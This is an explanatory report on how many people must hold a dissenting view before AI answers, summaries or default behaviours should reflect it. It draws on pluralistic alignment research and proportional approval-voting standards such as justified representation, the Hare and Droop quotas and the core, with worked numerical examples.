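# How Large a Dissenting Group Must Be Before AI Outputs Should Reflect It

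## What it means for an AI output to reflect a dissenting group

When AI systems answer questions on which people disagree, they include some views and leave out others. For example, a chatbot might explain the dispute over abortion in four paragraphs. A government office might use a language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text) to condense ten thousand public comments into one page. A recipe assistant might suggest chicken to a user who never mentioned a diet. Each of these outputs leaves out somebody's view, and the question is how many people have to hold a view before leaving it out becomes a fault.

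A dissenting group is a group of people who share a view on a question that differs from the most common view in the population counted. If 52% of people favour a policy, the 27% who want the opposite are a dissenting group, and a sect of a few hundred people can be one too. The threshold is the smallest share or number of people at which such a group has a claim to be reflected in an output.

### Why there is always a cutoff

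An answer that covered every position would be so long that few of the people who asked would read it. If a question about the ethics of eating animals has twenty distinct positions, and each takes three sentences to state and give its main reason, the answer runs to sixty sentences before comparing any of them.

Including a dissenting group's view makes an answer longer, and it can also lower readers' approval. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 people in the United States rate AI answers on 20 divisive political issues. Answers that gave a short paragraph to each side lost less than 10% in approval, on average, compared with answers that argued the reader's own side. But the loss reached 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attributed these large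 drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. "There are not two sides of this coin," one participant wrote about school vouchers. The experiment had only two sides per issue, so it doesn't show how adding a third or a seventh view would affect approval.

A system could also decline to answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed this in the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* gives the line as "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." Refusal treats all groups alike, but it leaves users with the views they have already heard, which seldom include those of small groups.

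An AI system can have a cutoff for which views it reflects even if nobody set one. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) observe in *Position*, a paper on building AI for people with differing values, that such training aims at an "average" preference and treats the variation around it as noise. A view that few raters hold may then fade from the answers. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), existing studies measure how much of a range of views a model covers but do not discuss which topics are left out or what the omissions imply.

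### What kind of output

What a cutoff does to a group depends on what the system is producing.

A single answer has room for a limited number of distinct views, statements or sentences, and its reader does not see the views it leaves out.

A summary of many people's opinions has limited space, but it still makes a factual claim about an identifiable set of people. If 800 of 10,000 comments object to a plan on religious grounds and the summary omits the objection, it misdescribes the comments, whether or not the objection has merit. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, make a related distinction between describing what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it. A tool that estimates public opinion should keep the proportions it finds, while a tool for deliberation may bring forward arguments that people have neglected.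 Both approaches are defensible, provided the developer says which one the tool uses.

A rare view can appear in a fraction of an AI's answers to many users, whereas a single reply either includes it or doesn't. The number of relevant conversations is large. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from a single week, which found that about 5.75% of US conversations in the consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues.

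The last kind is a default rule of behaviour, which the system follows unless told otherwise. A default is hard to divide. An assistant either asks about diet before it suggests a recipe or it doesn't, so a group that makes up 6% of users cannot have 6% of the rule. To get public input on its defaults, OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank four candidate answers to each of several prompts for *Collective alignment* (2025), then compared their rankings with those of a model applying the existing Model Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, deferred others and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. But it worked from preferences that the crowd shared, which gave small groups little influence, and it acknowledged that on some disagreements "no single default will satisfy everyone."

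### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues gave the field its three standard terms for how a model can accommodate disagreement.

A response is Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer to the question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the general public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. To find these answers, Sorensen and colleagues propose surveying a population, grouping similar responses, and then polling again to remove the unreasonable ones, for example by setting a minimum level of support, though they don't suggest a figure. They warn that too wide a window produces false balance, where a weakly supported position appears equal to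 better-supported ones. To prevent this, they propose stating how much support each view has.

Steerable pluralism means the system answers from a particular perspective when asked to. Its response must faithfully reflect the requested attribute, such as a school of thought or a culture.

Under distributional pluralism, a model asked the same question many times gives each answer as often as the population it is meant to match does. A view does not have to pass a test of reasonableness to be included, which Sorensen and colleagues count as a weakness because a harmful opinion that many people hold will come up often.

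Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their example, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. An Overton-pluralistic answer covers all three positions. If a steerable system is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it gives a coherent argument based on that priority. A distributionally pluralistic system, run many times, gives the three answers about 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

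Their survey, which covers work up to mid-October 2026, refines the terms in ways that matter for small groups. Each kind of pluralism is incomplete until someone says whose judgments define success: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Coverage also needs a partner. Coverage is the fraction of the views people actually support that the answer contains, and a model can raise it by listing everything imaginable; so Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the fraction of the views in the answer that people actually support. (Benchmarks of coverage already exist, among them OvertonBench and PluralEval, which *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes.)

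For distributional pluralism they give a small worked case. The members of some group choose among three answers in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The usual measure of error, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1

A model can get a good distance score even when its outputs omit a view held by one person in ten, so a developer who reports only that score would not notice the omission.

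### From a mention to a change of rule

An AI output can reflect a view to quite different degrees. Suppose 5% of the population believes it is wrong to kill animals for food.

1. The output mentions the view: "Some people think that eating meat is wrong."
2. The output states the reasons fairly: it explains that animals can suffer and that, on this view, a person's enjoyment of a meal cannot justify killing one.
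3. The output gives the view space or frequency in proportion: about one sentence in twenty, or the leading place in about one answer in twenty.
4. The developer changes a default rule to accommodate the view: the recipe assistant asks every user about diet before it suggests meat.

These ways of reflecting a group don't follow a simple order from weakest to strongest. Strict proportion can give a small group less than a fair statement of its reasons would, since 5% of a 200-word answer is ten words, which is enough to mention a view but not to argue for it. A changed default may also serve a group whose beliefs the system never mentions, as when the assistant asks its question about diet without explaining why.

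The second level sets the highest standard for quality. Stray and colleagues take their standard from John Stuart Mill, who argued that people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form." A sentence that the group's members would reject as a caricature counts as a mention at best. The fourth level affects everyone else the most, because it changes what people get even if they never asked about the subject. The same threshold is unlikely to suit both a passing mention and a rule for all users.

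### Views that a user asks for

When a user asks for the best case for veganism, giving it doesn't displace any other group's view, so the small size of a group is a poor reason to refuse. Views compete for space when an AI decides which ones to include without being asked for them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat requests for a particular viewpoint differently from other questions. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*). Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude calls for "the best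 case for most viewpoints if asked", and for an attempt to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

Steerable pluralism needs a limit. Sorensen and colleagues note that developers may want to disallow some perspectives, such as hate speech. That limit depends on the content of a view and hardly at all on how many people hold it.

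Including dissenting views that users didn't request matters because people can only ask for views they know exist. People also seem to want information from these systems more than advocacy or advice. Requests about whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in Anthropic's sample, and users more often asked things like where the candidates stand. The system chooses what to include when it answers such questions.

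OpenAI's rule against guessing also matters here. If a chatbot inferred from past conversations that a user belonged to a small sect, and answered from the sect's point of view without saying so, the sect's members would see their views reflected but no one else would come across them.

### The people counted

A group's share depends on the reference population, which is the set of people the developer chooses to measure it against. In an invented but reasonably realistic example, 300,000 adults, all in one country, object on principle to a certain medical procedure. They make up a larger share of that country's adults than of the world's.

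| Reference population | People in it | Of whom object | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the country | 10,000,000 | 300,000 | 3% |
| Adults in the world | 6,000,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.005% |
| Users of the system | 2,000,000 | 120,000 | 6% |
| People whom the procedure affects | 500,000 | 200,000 | 40% |

With a threshold of 5%, these objectors have a claim if they are counted as a share of users or of the people affected, but not as a share of the country or the world. Their opinions are the same in every row, and only the population they are measured against changes. Arguing about the right percentage is therefore pointless until the parties agree on whom to count.

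A country's adults are the natural population for a question about that country's laws. Counting users is easy for a company, but it gives no weight to people who cannot afford the product or don't trust it. Counting the people affected gives the most weight to those with the most at stake, but someone has to decide who is affected, and on a question like abortion that decision is a large part of the dispute. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution of opinion a general system such as ChatGPT should match, but they don't answer the question.

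In practice, convenience often determines who is consulted. OpenAI consulted roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries, but all had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. OpenAI listed the resulting selection bias among the study's limitations.

Comparing a model's outputs with a large population can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of the first and 20% of the second preferring option A. If a model reverses these percentages, its estimate for the whole population is still correct at 50%. Few researchers have looked for this kind of error in the coverage of views. Every study of Overton pluralism that met the survey's criteria used an undivided population as its reference, and none checked coverage against the views of a particular country or subgroup.

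### A population of 1,000

To compare thresholds, suppose 1,000 people disagree on a question of values that no further fact would settle. They fall into groups of 520 (52%), 270 (27%), 120 (12%), 60 (6%) and 30 (3%). The group of 520 holds the most common view. The other four are dissenting groups and total 480 people, nearly half.

Each person holds exactly one of the five views, and the 1,000 people are the entire reference population. If they were a random sample from a larger population, the 30 could represent anywhere from about 2% to 4% of it, and it would be unclear whether the group met a 3% threshold.

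Somebody also had to decide how to divide people into groups. The 120 might include 60 people who reach their conclusion from scripture and 60 who reach it from distrust of the state, and an analyst who sorted by reasons would count six groups. The groups of 60 and 30 disagree on the main question, but both might approve of one sentence about freedom of conscience and so could share a place. Nobody can tell from the numbers what each group believes, either. The 30 could be a peaceful religious community, a movement that wants its neighbours expelled, or people with a rare disability whom the question concerns more than anyone else.

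## Quotas derived from the number of places in an output

The simplest way to fill an output with room for eight statements is to include the eight that the most people approve. In the population of 1,000, this could leave out nearly half the people. If the 520 who hold the most common view all approve the same eight statements, those statements fill every place, because no other group's statement gets more than 270 approvals.

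Researchers in computational social choice, the mathematical study of voting rules, have looked for methods that avoid this result. Their papers are mostly about committees, where voters choose k winners from a longer list of candidates. The same mathematics applies to a written output if statements are treated as candidates and places in the text as seats. The share of the population a group needs to claim a place then depends on how many places the output has.

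### Justified representation

Each person fills in an approval ballot by marking every statement they approve, without ranking them. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, used such ballots to define justified representation (JR), a minimum standard for any choice of k statements. Applying it takes three steps:

1. Divide the number of people by the number of places. The result, n/k, is the Hare quota, which takes its name from Thomas Hare, who proposed it for elections.
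2. Find every cohesive group of at least that size. A group is cohesive if all its members approve at least one common statement.
3. Make sure that at least one member of each of these groups approves something in the output.

With 1,000 people and eight places, the Hare quota is 125 people. An output that gives all eight places to statements backed by a group of 520 violates justified representation (JR) if another group of 270 all support the same statement but none of the statements they support is included, because 270 exceeds the quota.

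Let Aᵢ be the set of statements that person i approves, and let W be the output. W violates JR if there is a group S with |S| ≥ n/k whose members all approve at least one statement in common (⋂ᵢ∈S Aᵢ ≠ ∅), but none of them approves any statement in W (Aᵢ ∩ W = ∅ for every i ∈ S).

Aziz and colleagues proved that a simple method finds a suitable output for every possible set of ballots. The method picks the statement with the most supporters, sets those supporters aside, and repeats this with the people who remain until it has filled k places. To see why this works, suppose that n/k people shared a statement but supported none of the chosen ones. Their statement was available in every round, so each round must have picked a statement with at least n/k new supporters. After k rounds, the method would have set aside all n people, so no such group could remain.

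Checking an output for JR is also easy. For each statement that the output omits, count the supporters who approve nothing in the output. If every count is below n/k, the output satisfies JR. (Dividing the largest count by n/k gives the JR value, which auditors can use to compare outputs.)

This check also shows that JR is a weak requirement. If exactly 125 people share a statement and one of them approves something in the output, the output still satisfies JR even if the other 124 approve nothing in it. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 24 people and four places. Four statements together cover everyone. A certain fifth statement has too few supporters to meet the quota of six, but any output that contains it also satisfies JR.

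A stricter rule would require the output to include something for every member of every cohesive group, but this is sometimes impossible. In another of Chingoma and colleagues' cases, 12 people share three places, so the quota is four. Four statements have four supporters each, with some people supporting more than one, and no three of the statements cover all the supporters. In experiments on real and synthetic ballots, though, Chingoma and colleagues found that the stricter rule could often be met, so a developer could aim for it and use JR when it can't be met.

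### The Droop quota

The Hare quota is higher than it needs to be. Suppose that k + 1 separate groups, with no members in common, each contain more than n/(k + 1) people. Together they would contain more than

(k + 1) × n/(k + 1) = n

people, which is more than the whole population. So at most k separate groups can exceed n/(k + 1), and k places are enough to give each of them one. The Droop quota, which Henry Richmond Droop proposed in 1881, uses this bar: a group needs more than n/(k + 1) members.

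The threshold cannot be any lower. If 900 people form nine groups of exactly 900/9 = 100, with nothing in common between the groups, a rule that gave groups of that size a claim would create nine claims for an output with eight places.

The difference between the quotas matters most in short outputs. When k = 1, the Hare quota is n, the entire population. As Casey and Elkind (2025) point out in *Justified Representation*, JR then applies only if everyone approves of a single statement. In the population of 1,000, a one-statement answer could give the view of the 30 and still satisfy the Hare version of JR. Under the Droop quota, a group needs more than 500 people, so the 520 have a claim and that answer fails the Droop version. Most elections that use the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates, use the Droop quota. These include national elections in Australia, Ireland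 and Malta.

A default rule of behaviour usually has only one place (k = 1), since an assistant either follows the rule or doesn't. No dissenting group can then pass either quota, because a group larger than half the population would hold the most common view. If dissenters have a claim to a different default, it must rest on something other than a quota.

### How much space each group needs

With eight places, the group of 120, or 12% of the population, is too small to claim a place under the Hare quota of 125 but large enough under the Droop quota, which is 1,000/9, or about 111.1. The table gives the smallest number of places at which each group has a claim, assuming its members share a statement.

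| Group | Places needed (Hare) | Places needed (Droop) |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 2 | 1 |
| 270 | 4 | 3 |
| 120 | 9 | 8 |
| 60 | 17 | 16 |
| 30 | 34 | 33 |

If each statement takes 25 words, an answer with eight places is 200 words long. The group of 60 would need an answer of at least 400 words, and the group of 30 would need at least 825. Few chatbot replies have room for that many distinct statements, but a long report on a public consultation might.

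A developer who sets the number of places in an output also sets the threshold for including a group. Cutting an answer from eight places to four raises the Hare threshold from 12.5% to 25%, and the Droop threshold from about 11% to 20%. A fixed rule such as "include every view held by 5%" does not account for the number of places. Twenty groups could each make up 5%, and an eight-place answer could include only eight of them.

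The choice of reference population matters as much as the length of the output. In the earlier example, the objectors to a medical procedure are 3% of their country's adults but 40% of the people affected. Under the Hare quota, an output would need at least 34 places for the objectors to earn one if the reference population is the country's adults, but only three if it is the people affected.

### Groups with a claim to several places

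JR guarantees a large group no more than a small one. If the 520 have one statement in an eight-place output, JR guarantees them nothing more. Three stronger standards let a group of at least ℓ quotas claim ℓ places. They differ in what the group must agree on and in what counts as receiving ℓ places.

- Proportional justified representation (PJR) covers groups of ℓ quotas whose members all approve the same ℓ statements. The output must contain at least ℓ statements that somebody in the group approves.
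- Extended justified representation (EJR), which Aziz and colleagues introduced together with JR, covers the same groups. At least one member must personally approve ℓ statements in the output.
- EJR+, from Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, asks for less agreement. If all members of a group of ℓ quotas approve even one statement that the output omits, at least one of them must approve ℓ statements that it includes.

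An invented example shows how they differ. Eight people comment on a plan to close a library, and a summary has four places, so the Hare quota is two people. People 1 to 4 oppose the closure and people 5 to 8 support it.

| Statement | Approved by |
|---|---|
| A: The library should stay open | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B: The council should save money elsewhere | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C: Children need somewhere quiet to study | 1, 2 |
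| D: Older people go there for company | 3, 4 |
| E, F and G: Three reasons for closing it | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The four opponents make up two quotas and agree on two statements, A and B, so they can claim two places.

A summary made of A, E, F and G satisfies JR because everyone approves at least one statement in it. It violates PJR because the opponents together approve only one of its statements.

A summary made of C, D, E and F satisfies PJR, because the opponents as a group approve both C and D. But each opponent approves only one of the two, so the summary violates EJR.

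Now suppose that person 4 stops approving B. The four opponents then share only statement A, so they no longer count as a group that agrees on two statements, and the same summary of C, D, E and F satisfies EJR. It still violates EJR+, because all four opponents approve A, the summary omits it, and none of them approves two statements in the summary. The group loses its claim to a second place under EJR because one person changed their mind about a side issue, but it keeps that claim under EJR+. A summary of A, B, E and F satisfies all of the standards both before and after the change.

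EJR+ is also easier to check than EJR. Deciding whether an output satisfies EJR is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast for every large set of ballots. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) notes that this makes it infeasible to measure how often a voting rule violates EJR in real data. For EJR+, a program only has to go through each omitted statement and each value of ℓ and count the supporters who have fewer than ℓ statements in the output.

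Brill and Peters tested how demanding the standards are by drawing random committees of 10 from 50 candidates, with 100 simulated voters. Across many settings, random committees easily satisfied PJR and EJR, while EJR+ was almost always much harder to meet. So when a developer reports that an output satisfies EJR, a random choice might have satisfied it too.

If each group in the population of 1,000 approves only its own statements and has enough of them, the stronger standards divide eight places as follows.

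| Group | Places it can claim (Hare) | Places it can claim (Droop) |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 4 | 4 |
| 270 | 2 | 2 |
| 120 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclaimed places | 2 | 1 |

The lower quota helps the group of 120 here, but it can also hurt small groups by strengthening the claims of large ones. With five places, the Hare quota is 200, so the group of 520 can claim two places and the group of 270 can claim one, which leaves two free. The Droop quota is about 166.7. The group of 520 is more than three times that size, so it can claim three places. The group of 270 still gets one, which leaves one place for the three smallest groups to compete for.

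### Which methods meet the Droop versions

Casey and Elkind asked whether the guarantees still hold when the quota drops from Hare to Droop. For each of seven standards in the JR family, they found a voting rule that satisfies the Droop version.

Some rules satisfy EJR+ at the Droop quota without any change. One is Proportional Approval Voting, which gives each person one point for the first statement they approve in the output, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third and so on, and picks the output with the highest total. Finding that output is computationally hard, but Casey and Elkind proved that a faster version also satisfies EJR+ at this quota. It starts from any output and swaps statements one at a time for as long as a swap raises the total by at least 1/k².

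Other rules need an adjustment. The Method of Equal Shares gives everyone an equal budget and lets supporters of a statement pool their money to buy it a place. In its usual form it can violate even JR at the Droop quota. Raising each person's budget from 1 to

(k + 1)n / (kn + 1)

fixes this, and for 1,000 people and eight places the new budget is about 1.125. The supporters of a statement can then afford it with a smaller group, but the population as a whole still cannot buy more than eight.

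In simulations with 500 voters and 10 places, where the Hare quota is 50 and the Droop quota is 46, the unadjusted Method of Equal Shares rarely violated JR at the Droop quota. But for a large range of settings, its results rarely or never satisfied the stronger EJR+ standard at that quota.

### The core

A stronger standard, the core, allows any group to object to an output by proposing an alternative. A group the size of ℓ quotas may propose up to ℓ statements. The objection succeeds if every member approves more statements in the proposal than in the entire existing output. An output is in the core if no group can make a successful objection.

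Aziz and colleagues gave an example in which EJR holds but the core fails. Twenty people share ten places, so the Hare quota is two. Three people approve statements P and Q, three approve P and R, and the other fourteen approve nine other statements. An output with P and those nine satisfies EJR. But the first six people make up three quotas, so they can propose three statements, P, Q and R, which would give each of them two approved statements instead of one. An output with P, Q, R and seven of the nine would resolve their objection.

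The core and EJR+ protect against different problems. In the library case, after person 4 has dropped B, no two statements would give all four opponents more than they have. The summary of C, D, E and F is therefore in the core, even though it violates EJR+.

For more than a decade, nobody knew whether every set of ballots has an output in the core. Earlier results covered special cases, such as outputs with at most eight places. In September 2026, *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* extended this to nine places and described the general question as unresolved. In *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved that the core is never empty, for any ballots and any number of places. Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, has verified the theorem for the Hare quota.

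#### The payment certificate

The proof uses a system of imaginary payments. Each person has a budget of 1, pays some of it to statements in the output that they approve, and keeps the rest as a reserve. The payments must meet four conditions:

- (P1) Each person's payments and reserve add up to 1.
- (P2) Each person's reserve is at least as large as their biggest single payment.
- (P3) For every omitted statement, the reserves of its supporters add up to less than the quota.
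- (P4) No included statement receives more than the quota in total.

If such payments exist, the output must be in the core. Suppose that a group prefers another set of statements. Let each member pay the old amount for any approved statement that appears in both sets, and their full reserve for any approved statement that is new. Every member approves more statements in the alternative, so each gains at least one more approved statement than they lose. A reserve is never smaller than a payment, so each member now pays at least 1, and the group's total payment is at least its number of members. But by (P3) and (P4), each statement in the alternative receives at most the quota, and the new ones receive less. So the group has fewer members than the quota multiplied by the number of statements in the alternative, which makes it too small to propose them.

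Suppose an eight-place output for the population of 1,000 contains four statements from the group of 520, two from the group of 270, one from the group of 120 and one from the group of 60. Each person can split their budget equally between their approved statements and their reserve.

| Group | Statements included | Each person's reserve | Group's total reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 4 | 1/5 | 104 |
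| 270 | 2 | 1/3 | 90 |
| 120 | 1 | 1/2 | 60 |
| 60 | 1 | 1/2 | 30 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 30 |

Every total is below both the Hare quota of 125 and the Droop quota of 111.1. Each included statement receives the same amount as its group's total reserve, so (P4) holds too, and the output is in the core at both quotas. If the developer replaced the statement from the 120 with a fifth statement from the 520, the 120 would have nothing to pay for, so their reserves would total 120. That is acceptable under the Hare quota but too high under the Droop quota.

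#### Finding an output in the core

Becker and colleagues call the property behind this certificate core+. It is stricter than the core and also implies EJR+. To find an output that satisfies it, they score each output by how evenly people can spread their budgets under (P1), (P2) and (P4). Finding the highest-scoring output is computationally hard but unnecessary. An algorithm can start with any k statements and swap one at a time, as long as each swap raises the score by a set amount. When it stops, the output satisfies core+.

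The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the numbers of people and statements increase. For eight places at the Hare quota, it needs at most 391 swaps regardless of how many people fill in ballots, although each round of comparisons takes longer with more people.

Most of this carries over to the Droop quota. Becker and colleagues proved that an output in the Droop core always exists and can be found in polynomial time. An output that satisfies the Droop version of core+ also always exists. Their method can get as close as desired, but it is not known whether an exact solution can be computed in polynomial time.

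#### The part that AI played

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found both the voting rule and the proof that it satisfies core+, during what Becker and colleagues describe as a lengthy interactive session. The researchers had set out to find an output only approximately in the core. The model first reached an approximation factor of about 2.065. Their repeated prompts to improve the bound and try other approaches then led it to the payment method. The researchers suggested aiming for core+, checked the argument and rewrote the proofs.

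*The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's collection of open problems, credits the solution to humans and AI together. Peters told Epoch AI that the team would probably not have found the proof without the model, but that the model did not seem able to solve the problem from a simple prompt. Epoch AI had asked for a set of ballots with an empty core, and the proof shows that none exists.

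### Whether a proportional share is fair

The claim that a group of n/k people ought to have a place rests on intuition, and none of these theorems proves it. Aziz and colleagues write only that, intuitively, each such group "deserves" a representative (their quotation marks). The idea is that the places are a shared resource in which everyone has an equal stake. If eight places belong equally to 1,000 people, each place belongs to 125 of them, and any 125 who agree on how to use one can reasonably complain if they get nothing. The core makes this complaint concrete because the group can name what it would have chosen with its share.

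This reasoning is strongest when places give a group power. In a parliament, for example, a group with a third of the seats can use them in every vote. Statements in an AI's answer instead inform a reader, and repeating a view often tells the reader less than adding a new one.

Chingoma and colleagues argue on similar grounds that diversity can matter more than proportion in online deliberation and AI alignment. A diverse summary gives a broader picture of opinion, and people may trust a process more if they can see that it considered their contribution. If diversity is the aim, larger groups should not receive extra places. Chingoma and colleagues conclude that, of the usual standards, only JR fits this aim, because the others all give larger groups extra places.

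The two aims can conflict. With five places, one statement for each of the five groups would cover all 1,000 people. But if the group of 520 agrees on two statements, EJR gives it two places even at the Hare quota, and at least one of the three smallest groups gets no place.

Covering as many people as possible can give very small groups too much of the output. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 98 of 100 people approve both A and B, one approves only C and one approves only D. With three places, a method that maximizes coverage picks C, D and only one of A and B. Two people's choices then fill two-thirds of the output, which is misleading if the output is meant to summarize what all 100 people said.

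Proportional claims also have an advantage when people disagree about how to define the groups. If each group got one place, the 520 could gain places by splitting into five groups with slightly different reasons, whereas splitting doesn't increase their total share under a quota.

Proportion therefore suits a summary that describes a known set of people, while coverage is easier to justify for a single answer meant to inform someone about a debate. JR is a reasonable minimum for both.

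### Minorities without a common statement

The quotas protect people only if they agree on something that could go into the output. Suppose the 120 are four circles of 30, each with its own statement, and nobody approves another circle's statement. Together they make up 12% of the population, yet no standard in the JR family guarantees any of them a place in an eight-place output. The output would need 33 places before any one circle could claim a place under the Droop quota.

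Brill and Peters cite earlier criticism of this dependence on agreement. Large cohesive groups were uncommon in other researchers' experiments, which partly explains why random committees so often satisfied EJR. EJR+ helps groups that agree on one statement but not on several, though it doesn't help people who agree on none.

The core does not help them either. Suppose a group with nothing in the output could successfully object by proposing ℓ statements. The group would need at least ℓ quotas of members, each approving at least one of the ℓ statements. The statements would then average at least one quota of supporters within the group, so at least one statement must have that many. Those supporters share a statement and have nothing in the output, which already violates JR. The stronger standards improve the position of groups that have some representation, but they do not change the size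 a group needs to get its first place.

Whether a group shares a statement depends partly on which statements are available. If every available statement combines the conclusion of the 120 with either a religious or a political reason, they may split into two groups of 60, each too small to have a claim in an eight-place output. If a statement gave the conclusion without a reason, all 120 would share it and pass the Droop quota.

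Separate groups can benefit in the same way. If the 60 and the 30 both approve a sentence about freedom of conscience, they form a cohesive group of 90, which is entitled to a place if the output has at least 12 places under the Hare quota or 11 under the Droop quota. A language model can write such statements on request, so whoever directs the drafting can considerably influence which minorities count as cohesive. However, a statement vague enough for everyone to approve may convey little of what any of them believe.

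### Including groups below the quota

JR specifies whom an output must not ignore and leaves the developer free to include anyone else. An electoral threshold, by contrast, normally bars parties below it from receiving seats.

In the five-place case, the Hare quota is 200, so only the groups of 520 and 270 have a claim under JR. Yet the simple method that Aziz and colleagues used to prove that JR is always achievable would include all five groups. At each step it picks the statement supported by the most people who are still unrepresented, so it would pick one from the 520, then the 270, the 120, the 60 and the 30. A developer who gave the 30's place to a second statement from the 520 would still satisfy JR, but could not cite JR as the reason for that choice.

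Even under the stronger standards, some places often remain unclaimed. In the eight-place output, the groups that meet the Hare quota can claim six places. The other two can go to statements from the groups of 120 and 60 without violating anyone's claim, and the payments in the table above show that the result is still in the core.

The guarantees depend only on who approves which statements, not on whether a view is true, whether it threatens anyone or how much its holders have at stake. With eight places, neither quota guarantees the 30 a place or gives a reason to exclude them. This applies equally if they are people with a rare disability or a movement that wants its neighbours expelled.

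## Writing answers and summaries to a quota

The quota rules are ways of choosing among statements that somebody has already written. But a chatbot usually starts with only a question, and a summarising tool starts with hundreds or thousands of comments in people's own words. Both need a set of statements to choose from before they can meet a quota.

Language models do not reliably produce a representative summary when asked for one. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. They had 18 language models summarise the opinions, and the summaries consistently under-represented minority views.

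To score so many summaries, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on human ratings. They recruited 4,500 more people, each of whom wrote an opinion and then rated a summary on several points, including how well it represented that opinion. The small model's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so its scores for the 18 summarisers are rough. The best general-purpose language model reached only about 0.20.

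### Two kinds of query and a loop

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed a way to build the quota into the writing. A voting procedure decides how many people each statement has to satisfy, and a language model does the work that involves language. The procedure needs only two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query gives the model one person's views and one statement. The model predicts how that person would rate the statement.
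- A generative query gives the model a set of people and a number r. The model writes the statement that makes the r-th highest rating in the set as high as possible.

The number r controls how broad the statement has to be. With r = 1, it only has to delight one person. If r is the size of the whole set, it has to suit even the least satisfied member, which usually means a lowest common denominator. Fish and colleagues set r to the Hare quota, n/k, and run a loop:

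1. Generate the statement that maximises the (n/k)-th highest rating among the people who remain.
2. Add it to the output.
3. Predict everyone's rating of it, and set aside the n/k people who rate it highest.
4. Repeat until the output has k statements.

The simple method that proves justified representation (JR) achievable is similar, but it sets aside all of a statement's supporters at once. Here each statement sets aside only n/k people. In the population of 1,000 with eight places, the first statement for the group of 520 sets aside 125 of them, and the other 395 can still claim more statements.

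A national consultation would not fit into one prompt. Fish and colleagues proved that the model can work from random samples instead, and that the necessary sample size does not grow with the population, as long as people's opinions have some structure. Without that assumption, a model given the opinions of even slightly fewer than n/k people at a time cannot guarantee justified representation (JR).

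### Balanced justified representation

If the model answers both kinds of query perfectly, the loop satisfies a standard that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation (BJR). It starts by matching every person to one statement in the output, so that each statement stands for n/k people, rounded up or down. Write ω(i) for the statement matched to person i, and uᵢ for that person's ratings. The output satisfies BJR if some balanced matching leaves no group S, possible statement α and rating level θ for which

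|S| ≥ n/k, and uᵢ(α) ≥ θ > uᵢ(ω(i)) for every i in S.

There is no group of quota size whose members would all reach a certain level of agreement with the same alternative statement, but all fall below that level with their own statements.

In the library example, JR allowed a summary with one statement for the four opponents of closure and three for the four supporters. BJR rules out that summary because each statement represents two people, so two opponents would be matched to a reason for closing the library even though they agree on a statement against it.

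The stronger standards in the JR family can make the output blander, because they add up a person's ratings of all the statements. Suppose two people share two places for statements. Each rates a statement in their own terms at 3 and one in the other person's terms at 0, and both rate either of two vaguer statements at 2. The version of extended justified representation (EJR) for graded ratings rules out the two specific statements, since the two vague ones give each person a total of 4 instead of 3. Fish and colleagues prefer BJR, which rules out the vague pair, because vague, inoffensive statements reveal little about what people think.

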